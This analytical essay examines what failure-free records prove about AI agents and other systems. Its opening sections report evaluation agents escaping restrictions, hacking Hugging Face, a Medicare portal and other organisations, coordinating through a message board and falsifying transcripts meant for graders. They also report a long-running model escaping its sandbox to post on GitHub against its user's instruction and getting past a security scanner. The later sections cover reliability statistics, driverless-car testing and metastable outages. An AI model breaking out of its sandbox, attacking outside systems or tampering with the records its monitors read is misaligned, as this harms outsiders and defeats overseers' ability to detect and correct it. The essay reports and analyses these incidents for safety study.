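These trends look like leading indicators, but OpenAI calculated them only after it knew what to look for, and published them only for training that contributed to the model behind the attack. There is no comparison group, just as there was none for the testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

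One precursor was visible without any new measurement, because many of the tasks appeared to be impossible. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget has little to do except look for another way to pass. ExploitGym had estimated that 30–40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

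OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but its own timeline makes the combination appear less rare. In May, agents with impossible tasks were already searching for ways around restrictions and leaving each other notes. In July, the evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that joined the message board were probably a few per cent of them.

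By comparison, the March figures amount to at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories. The ratio between the two rates has no precise meaning, because one measures alerts in ordinary coding work and the other measures agents' presence on a message board. But the gap is a hundredfold or more, so the March record would have been a very poor forecast for the evaluations.

The investigators also found that some agents expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both findings can be true if the monitors use a different log from the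 transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. If they don't, an agent could tamper with the record that is supposed to reveal its misconduct.

The independent account also has weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, saw only the data the company supplied, and let it redact non-public information, although they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they report that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. These problems probably affect the counts of agents and messages less than the descriptions of what the agents intended.

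### A clean report on the day of discovery

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the breach, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about a different episode. The episode involved a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access to the model and monitored what it did.

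The model soon misbehaved in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one case, its user told it to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, it got around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable alone.

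OpenAI paused access. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

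One of those low-severity cases was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before taking effect. The label is reasonable if severity means actual harm, but if it means potential harm, the case may have been a near miss, depending on what else was running on the machine.

OpenAI then restored limited access and wrote that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" since redeployment began several weeks earlier. The statement covers only this model's internal use and doesn't include any measure of how much use that was. During the same weeks, other OpenAI agents were breaking into Hugging Face from an evaluation environment. The statement may well have been accurate, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it as a description of OpenAI's agents in general.

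### Would the safeguards on public products have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the breach is weak evidence about the products it sells, because the agents ran without the safeguards it uses in production. It says its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software of its public coding product could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of its previous level. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

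The argument is partly convincing, since removing safeguards should make failures more likely. But OpenAI ran all these tests itself, on an attack it had already studied, and after using hindsight to improve its methods. The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, so Wijk and colleagues neither confirm nor dispute the claim. OpenAI also gives no figure for how often the same monitors would interrupt harmless runs.

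Flagging an action also doesn't stop it. The security tool flagged the agents on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but people who understood what the agents were doing let them continue.

### Failures found months later

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its old runs for other misconduct and found that one of its internal agents had entered an Australian government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and messages released to Australia's parliament. The agent was researching medical spending early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

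Nobody appears to have noticed the intrusion for almost eight weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it nearly 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The lack of alarms in both organisations' June records therefore reflected a failure that neither had detected.

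The harm seems to have been small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Australia's deputy prime minister calls the impact "relatively minor". However, the account kept changing. OpenAI's first email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a later report from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, says the agent downloaded login details. It also says the list of affected Australian institutions grew from four to five on 4 October, more than three months after the Medicare intrusion.

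Anthropic also found breaches when it looked back. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes one breach, in which an agent running Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the agent used credentials exposed by it to enter a security company's infrastructure. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

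The incidents were disclosed in a sudden cluster starting in mid-July, but the known breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic began in the spring. The apparent calm and the surge that followed therefore partly reflect when companies searched their old records. The disclosures alone can't show how much the underlying rate of breaches changed, because nobody has published comparable reviews of earlier years.

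### Calm, or warnings that people discounted?

OpenAI's record had shown agents repeatedly escaping their restrictions since May. It showed no serious harm to outsiders until the summer, but any record lacks such harm before the first serious failure.

In the Hugging Face case, there is strong evidence that people saw warnings and failed to stop the agents. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that statement, but it is plausible that the breach could have been prevented, because it came from the same evaluation that responders had examined on 27 June. If OpenAI had halted the evaluation until someone understood the message board, the July runs would probably not have started as they did.

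A failure to escalate explains only part of what happened, though. The May observation seems never to have reached the people in charge of incidents, and OpenAI has since written rules for escalating such reports. In June, the right specialists saw the alert and considered the behaviour tolerable. In July, they responded quickly to a confirmed compromise but treated it as a server fault, when the agents' behaviour was the more lasting problem. Escalating the July alarm would have helped only if someone more senior had recognised this.

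The decision in June may have been normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from the rules, or it may have been an ordinary misjudgement. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking, so a security tool that watches them will probably raise many false alarms. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff rightly dismissed, so it is unknown how many harmless runs they would have interrupted by stopping every run that raised one.

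The long-running model also escaped its sandbox, and the staff responsible for it paused access, rebuilt the safeguards and tested them before continuing. So OpenAI was able to treat an escape as a reason to stop. But an escape is easier to recognise as misconduct when an employee has asked for help with ordinary research than when the task is to break into software.

The "ignored warnings" explanation fits the Medicare and Anthropic cases less well, because the published accounts describe no earlier signal that anyone saw and dismissed. Those cases seemed calm because the problems went undetected. None of these cases shows that a long period without trouble made the agents more dangerous or their supervisors more careless. Testing that would require records of uneventful runs, which the companies have not published.

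## How much does a record without serious failures prove?

An operator whose system has had no serious failures can calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible given that record. That rate is often higher than people expect, and the calculation is valid only while the system and its use stay the same.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on each task with the same probability *p*, regardless of how earlier tasks went. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, the left side is almost exactly e^(−*np*), so *np* = −ln 0.05, which is about 3. After *n* tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known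 as the *rule of three*.

If an agent completes 2 million test tasks without a serious failure, its serious failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per million. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million tasks a day would have 15 serious failures a day. After a smaller test, the possible rate is much higher. Even if all 955 of a model's ordinary runs in the Princeton study had been free of serious failures, its rate could still be as high as about one in 320 tasks.

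Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the test would have had at most a 5% chance of coming out clean. This doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To work out that probability, an analyst also needs a judgment from before the test about how likely different failure rates are. Nor is the bound an estimate of the true rate, since an agent that never fails would produce the same clean record.

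If the operator counts days of live service instead of tasks, the bound after 30 days without a serious failure is 0.1 failures a day, whether the service handles a thousand tasks a day or 10 million. A failure-free record of any length is therefore consistent with an average of up to three failures over the next period of the same length and volume. One failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*n*.

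The formula holds only if the operator detects every failure. If the operator detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and the 2 million clean tasks are compatible with up to 30 serious failures a day.

The formula also treats every run as an independent trial. If an operator runs the same 1,000 tasks 2,000 times each, and each task always ends the same way, the 2 million results count as only 1,000 trials, and the bound for new tasks is three in a thousand. Results also aren't independent when agents influence each other. The joint attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents was closer to one failure than to 700 separate ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this kind of dependence by letting a failure change the chance that the next run also fails.

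### Failure rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argue that no feasible test can verify the low failure rates that aircraft require. Their example is a computer system whose chance of failing during a 10-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion, or one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 running at once.

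A limit of one failure per 10 billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a limit ten times looser, one failure per billion hours. If one critical system on each aircraft failed at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

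Engineers can try to avoid so much testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyse, one program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug and on less than 0.1% after they removed its sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

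Redundancy improves reliability less when the redundant programs tend to fail on the same inputs. If three separately written programs vote on each answer, each fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of a program a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Pan and colleagues cite recent evidence that AI agents built on the same model also tend to fail together, so a second agent that checks the first may add much less safety than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Testing can't easily show how often agents fail together, because joint failures that occur once in 10 million hours would probably not appear in a century of operation.

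Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls to about 1.3 years. Simulated tasks might offer AI agents some of this advantage, but only if something can judge each result correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test environment and the judge of the results can be trusted.

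Their original paper also estimates how long a calm period is likely to last. If an observer starts with no view about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The system therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. By this formula, the agent with 2 million clean tests has an even chance of completing its next 2 million tasks without failing. At 10 million tasks a day, those take less than five hours, and the chance of a clean first day is one in six.

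An observer who starts with more confidence in a system will also have more after a test without failures, but little of that confidence may come from the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but that its developers can test for only a thousand. If the test produces no failures, the developers can conclude that the system meets the requirement only if they essentially believed it did beforehand.

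Some later authors have read the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading in 2011. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available about it and how much testing someone will pay for. An AI service that handles 10 million tasks a day could complete 3 billion without a serious failure in 300 days, enough to bound its failure rate at one in a billion, but it would expose its users to the unverified risk during that time.

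### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, the death rate on United States roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. It would need to drive farther to show that its rate is lower.

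| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

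The mileage in the last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. If the driverless cars were only 5% safer, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles to prove it.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for Kalra and Paddock's main figures, because they used an exact formula for the failure-free case. Their other two tests for deaths each involve about 100 expected deaths, well above the 30 at which they consider the normal approximation adequate.

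In December 2025, Derek Jones raised a more practical objection on a mailing list for safety engineers. He asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that RAND was asking whether a manufacturer could prove a car safe before mass use. Regulators can see afterwards that most airliner types have had few accidents, but at certification they have to judge whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

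Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are more than enough to compare injuries and about the minimum needed to compare deaths, though even one death in the record would raise that minimum to roughly 435 million miles. Waymo gathered most of this evidence while carrying passengers rather than in testing, and its software changed along the way.

### Adding what engineers know beforehand

People who test a car on public roads already have some reason to think it safe. Bayesian statistics can include that reason as a *prior*, a set of probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before the test. But when the test produces few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior, and people who choose a prior for its mathematical convenience may add assumptions they can't defend.

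Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can justify, such as being 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method picks the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Let *θ* be the initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal *ε*, and let *p* be the higher rate that regulators would accept. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the true rate is at most *p* is at least

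*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

This is the worst case, in which a car that meets the goal only just meets it and a car that misses it is only just worse than *p*, where it is hardest to catch. With *p* set at the human death rate and *ε* at a hundredth of it, the formula gives these distances:

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
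|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An earlier conference paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), contrasts the same 69 million miles with RAND's 275 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make the required testing feasible if confidence is already relatively high. The reduction in testing comes from that initial confidence. A manufacturer that starts out 95% confident needs no road test, so the dispute is then about whether the 95% was justified.

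The conservative calculation can also require more miles than the other statistical methods. In a case with 43 deaths, it required 10 to 20 times as many.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on how many similar systems, checked in the same way, later proved safe. They are most hopeful about simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops a car, because engineers can verify these without understanding the machine-learning software. A permission gate outside the model might play the same role for an AI agent, but its builders would need data on how comparable gates performed to quantify their confidence.

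### New versions and new uses

All the bounds above assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini accepts that this assumption is normally false, but he considers the calculation useful because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

The assumption is especially weak for software, because a small edit to a program can change its behaviour in unrelated situations. A builder who thickens a beam, by contrast, can be fairly sure it is stronger. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the new version for a long time. For example, a fix Anthropic made in August 2025 removed a workaround and exposed a deeper fault in Claude's software.

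Most updates may be harmless, so discarding the old record after every update would be too strict. But the evidence that updates are harmless comes from past updates, which are far fewer than past tasks. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method whose *n* products so far have all succeeded. For an observer who starts with no view of the method, they put the probability that the next product also succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten good updates, the probability that the next one is also good is 92%, however many tasks each version handled.

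Even a small chance that an update introduced a fault can easily outweigh a long record. Suppose the old version completed a billion tasks without a serious failure, which bounds its failure rate at three per billion. If there is a 2% chance that the update introduced a fault that causes a serious failure once in a million tasks, this adds an expected 20 failures per billion. After the new version completes 3 million tasks without a serious failure, the chance that it has such a fault falls to 0.1%, and the expected addition falls to one per billion. At 10 million tasks a day this takes about seven hours, which is a good reason to release updates to a small group of users first.

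The record may not apply to a new use, even if the software stays the same. OpenAI's March 2026 monitoring record contained no top-level alerts. By the rule of three, even 10 million trajectories without one would put the upper bound on the alert rate at 0.3 per million. But that bound would apply only to ordinary coding work, not to the hacking tests in July.

Some of the old record still applies if the operator knows how the old and new uses compare. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a car that moves to less demanding roads. The earlier miles are informative there because the new failure rate is known to be unlikely to exceed the old one. An agent that goes from drafting emails to making payments, however, has moved to a more demanding use.

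### What a quiet record implies about the next month

The risk of failure may change with time even if nobody changes the software or its intended use. If the hazard rate is constant, a system that has survived a year is as likely to fail next month as it was in its first month. The rate typically falls when a system's owners find and repair its early faults, and a system that has survived is then less likely to fail in the next month than it was in its first. The rate can also rise, for instance because safeguards have weakened.

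A group of systems can appear to have a falling hazard rate even when none of them improves. Suppose an operator has one system that is equally likely to be safe, with a 1% chance of a serious failure each month, or risky, with a 10% chance. The risk in the first month is then 5.5%. A safe system has an 89% chance of going twelve months without a serious failure (0.99^12), and a risky one has a 28% chance (0.9^12). After a year without a serious failure, the probability that the system is safe is therefore 0.89/(0.89 + 0.28), or 76%, and the risk for the next month is about 3.2%. The operator has good reason to be more confident in the system even though it hasn't changed.

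A third possibility is a deteriorating system whose hazard is 1% in the first month and rises by one percentage point each month, reaching 13% in month 13. Its chance of surviving the first twelve months is 0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.88, or 44%. If all three possibilities are equally likely at the start, the results are as follows.

| Quiet months so far | Next month's risk, two possible systems | Next month's risk, three possible systems | Probability that the system is safe, out of three |
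|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 4.0% | 33% |
| 6 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 41% |
| 12 | 3.2% | 5.9% | 55% |
| 24 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 87% |

With three possibilities, a year without serious failures raises the probability that the system is safe from 33% to 55%, but it also raises the risk of a serious failure in the next month from 4.0% to about 5.9%. The probability that the system is deteriorating falls from 33% to 27%, but a deteriorating system would by then be so dangerous that this possibility accounts for 3.6 of the 5.9 percentage points.

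Whether the risk is higher or lower after the quiet year depends on how likely the operator thought the deteriorating system was at the start. If the operator gave it a probability below about 19% and split the rest equally between the other two, the risk would be lower than before the quiet year, and with a probability above that it would be higher. Two people who agree on every fact in the record can still disagree about whether the next month is safer than the first, because they began with different views of how the system might change.

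After two quiet years, the estimated risk falls even with three possibilities, because a system that deteriorated so quickly would most likely have failed by then. This reasoning only works if the hazard would have risen during those two years. If a system's hazard stays at 1% for two years and then jumps to 50%, no number of quiet months before the jump can distinguish it from the safe system.

A record without serious failures therefore can't be interpreted on its own. The twelve months in the example are reassuring if the hazard is constant, a warning if it may be rising, and nearly uninformative if even the risky system would usually survive a year. To tell which applies, an operator needs evidence about how the hazard changes, such as whether reviewers still check as carefully, what permissions the agent has gained or how its tasks have changed. Measuring the hazard directly is impractical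 for rare failures. Butler and Finelli observe that a failure probability that varies over time takes even more testing than a constant one, because the tester has to estimate it at each point in time.

### The turkey argument

Bertrand Russell, in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. Nassim Nicholas Taleb retold the story with a turkey in *The Black Swan* (2007). Each feeding makes the bird more confident that people mean it well, so after a thousand days it is most confident just before Thanksgiving, when it is in the most danger.

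The turkey mistakenly assumes a constant hazard rate. On that assumption, the rule of three puts the daily risk below 0.3% after a thousand days, and the calculation is correct. But the turkey doesn't know the farmer's plans, and more days of feeding wouldn't reveal them.

Taleb's turkey story is good evidence that a long calm period can coexist with great danger, but not that it usually does. Taleb chose an animal whose fate the reader already knows, and a farmer's dog could have an equally long record of daily meals without facing slaughter. A critic who applies the argument to an AI system has to offer some reason to expect a serious failure, such as a planned expansion of the agent's authority or a condition that testers have never tried. The feeding record also did not create the danger in the way that complacency might, since the farmer would have killed the turkey whether or not it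 felt safe.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A record can also show few catastrophes because the worst ones would have left nobody to compile it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), writing about human extinction, call this the "anthropic shadow". Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of occurring in some period and, if it occurs, a 90% chance of killing all potential observers. Of 100 possible histories, 50 contain no catastrophe, five contain one that somebody survived, and 45 contain no observers. Among the 55 histories with observers, only five, or about 9%, include a catastrophe, although its true probability is 50%.

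The bias is strongest for events that nobody could survive, because any surviving observer will find a record with no such events, however likely they were. How much to correct for this is disputed. One argument is that survival is itself evidence that such catastrophes are uncommon, which would offset at least part of the bias.

Nearly all failures of deployed AI systems, such as a deleted database or a fatal crash, leave plenty of people to record them, so the problem doesn't arise in this form. A milder version does affect comparisons between companies, because a serious failure can remove a product from the market. Anyone who judged driverless taxis in 2026 only by the fleets still on the road would leave out Cruise. Researchers can easily correct that bias by including companies that have left the market, but they can't add histories in which no one survived to record the failure.

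## How can a system become more fragile while its metrics stay good?

A record without serious failures is reassuring only if the hazard rate isn't rising, and it can rise for years without affecting the usual metrics. Pressure for output can gradually reduce safety margins, growing traffic can make a service unable to recover from a brief fault, and preventing small failures can make large ones more likely. Users can come to depend on a system that never seems to fail, and engineers can tune a system so closely to expected disturbances that it is vulnerable to others. Most of the evidence comes from shipping, spaceflight, data centres, forests and power grids. The evidence for deployed AI systems so far is little more than arguments by analogy, a few incidents and some experiments.

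### Safety margins under pressure for output

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes daily work as movement within three boundaries, past which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload is unacceptable, or the work is unsafe. Managers push for efficiency and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, because that is the only direction in which it becomes both cheaper and easier.

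A hazardous system can become more fragile without any change in its accident count, because it has several layers of defence and a breach of one has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose that 1,000 dangerous events a year pass through three independent checks, each of which misses one event in 100. All three will miss the same event about once in 1,000 years. If staff stop carrying out one of the checks, the other two will both miss an event about once in ten years, but the organisation still has a 90% chance of no accident in the next year. If staff drop a second check, there will be about ten accidents a year. To notice the loss of the first check, the organisation has to test each one separately, for example with planted faults.

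Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traces the accident to earlier decisions about the design of the ship and harbours, the loading of cargo and passengers, and the timetable. People in different departments each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. He interprets the court reports on the disasters at Flixborough, Bhopal and Chernobyl similarly.

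All four cases are accidents, and drift is easy to read into events afterwards. Every organisation changes its practices under cost pressure, so an investigator who starts from an accident will always find some changes that led towards it. Rasmussen makes a similar point about human error. People almost never follow instructions exactly, so investigators can always find someone who broke a rule. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that Rasmussen’s theory is coherent but not how often real organisations drift. Estimating that would require measuring safety margins over time, including at organisations that never had an accident.

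Rasmussen also doubts that wider safety margins work for long, because people adapt to them, as when drivers with better brakes drive less cautiously. He prefers to show people working near the boundary where it is and let them practise recovering from mistakes.

### Normalisation of deviance and the Challenger record

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one such case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damage to an O-ring as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They investigated, concluded that the seal still had enough safety margin and accepted the damage as a known risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared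 it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this *normalisation of deviance* and rejects the simpler explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules.

Before the Challenger accident, the space shuttle's most visible metric was perfect, with 24 successful missions out of 24. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record was still compatible with a loss rate of up to about one mission in nine. The damage to the O-rings was more informative. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, it occurred on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F, the coldest launch temperature until then. Managers overruled them, partly because damage had also occurred on a warm day. The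 link between cold and damage becomes clear only when the undamaged flights are included.

An accepted deviation can be a real danger and still be a poor guide to when a disaster will happen. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later estimated from the data available before the launch that the joint had at least a 13% chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F, but they already knew which part and which variable to analyse. The shuttle had many other parts with known problems, and most of the risks that NASA accepted did not destroy a vehicle. After the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, investigators found that insulating foam had broken off on more than 80% of the missions for which they had pictures.

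A better measure of normalisation is how far the accepted limit has moved from the original one. An organisation can track this by keeping the design standard fixed and recording every exception, including its size and who approved it.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies are making this mistake with AI agents by treating the absence of a successful attack as proof that an agent is secure. His argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement. OpenAI's handling of its agents before the Hugging Face breach fits the pattern only loosely. Vaughan's process requires a group to see earlier deviations and gradually relax its standard, and the published timeline does not show this happening.

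### Services that cannot recover from a brief fault

Some computing services stay down after the fault that disabled them is gone. Bronson and colleagues named this a *metastable failure* in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). They say that nothing in the past record points to such failures, and that these failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second. If a user's software gets no answer within two seconds, it sends the request once more. The server works through its queue in order, including requests whose senders have already given up. A fault then stops the server for ten seconds.

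| | Normal load of 450 requests a second | Normal load of 700 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the fault | None | None |
| Demand when every request is retried | 900 a second | 1,400 a second |
| After the fault has ended | The service recovers in about a minute | The queue grows by 400 requests a second |

At the higher load, the server works as fast as before, but the requests it processes have already timed out. Users' software therefore keeps sending retries, which keep the queue long.

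Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derive the load below which a service always recovers once the fault is gone. This threshold is the normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the failure can multiply the load or shrink the capacity. With a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and one retry per request, it is 1,000 divided by 2, or 500 requests a second. With two retries it would be 333, and with unlimited retries no load would be safe. If traffic grew from 450 to 700 over a year, the service would cross the 500 threshold while its success rate and availability stayed perfect. Only the ratio of load to threshold would reveal the change, rising from 0.9 to 1.4. After a failure, engineers would have to cut the load below 500 to restore the service, even though it had been handling 700 without trouble.

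Metastable failures are uncommon but serious. A team searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 of them, or at most 3.5% (Huang, 2022). But at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 failures, and outages most commonly lasted between four and ten hours. The reports were often vague, so the team had to use its own judgement and marked some cases as only plausible.

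A more recent example is Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025. It began with a fault in the address records of a database service, which engineers repaired in less than three hours. By then, a system that manages the servers Amazon rents to customers had so much overdue work that it could not catch up. It recovered only after engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of its machines.

Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that operators sometimes cannot avoid the vulnerable state. In the paper's example, avoiding it would mean leaving half the capacity idle. Huang and colleagues agree that operators choose to run vulnerable systems because doing so is more efficient. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it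 can process. A warning that fired whenever a system was vulnerable would therefore be on constantly at many well-run services and would nearly always be a false alarm.

A more useful warning would measure how vulnerable the service is. With a load of 700 and a capacity of 1,000, the service will still recover if engineers remove the fault before retries raise the load by about 43%. The danger depends on how quickly retries build up and how quickly staff can respond. Huang and colleagues also describe a case at Twitter in which longer queues made the software spend more time clearing its memory, which slowed the work and lengthened the queues further. A load test triggered the failure, but engineers could have measured the links between queue length, memory clearing and delay on ordinary days.

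Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is a symptom, and that the cause is an interaction between parts that each try to restore normal service but disrupt one another. In the example, the same load would be safe if the server handled first attempts before retries. The 700 new requests a second would fit within its capacity, so users would soon receive answers on time again, and the server could use its spare capacity to clear the old retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also report a failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers swung up and down, a pattern that a measure of overload could miss.

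Engineers are starting to look for such states before anything fails. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model for the same purpose. Brooker (2021) notes that people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems, and sees a similarity to Rasmussen's work. The similarity is strongest when operators raise the load for efficiency and cannot see how close they are to the threshold.

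AI services run on the same kind of infrastructure, so there is little reason to think they are immune to metastable failures. OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024 had some of the same features, although it was not strictly a metastable failure because the original cause was still present. A new monitoring service overloaded the system that controls OpenAI's servers, but stored address records kept products working for a while, which hid the problem as the rollout continued. Engineers then had trouble removing the monitoring service because they needed the overloaded control system to remove it. AI agents that retry failed actions could create similar loops, but evidence that this has caused a major outage is lacking.

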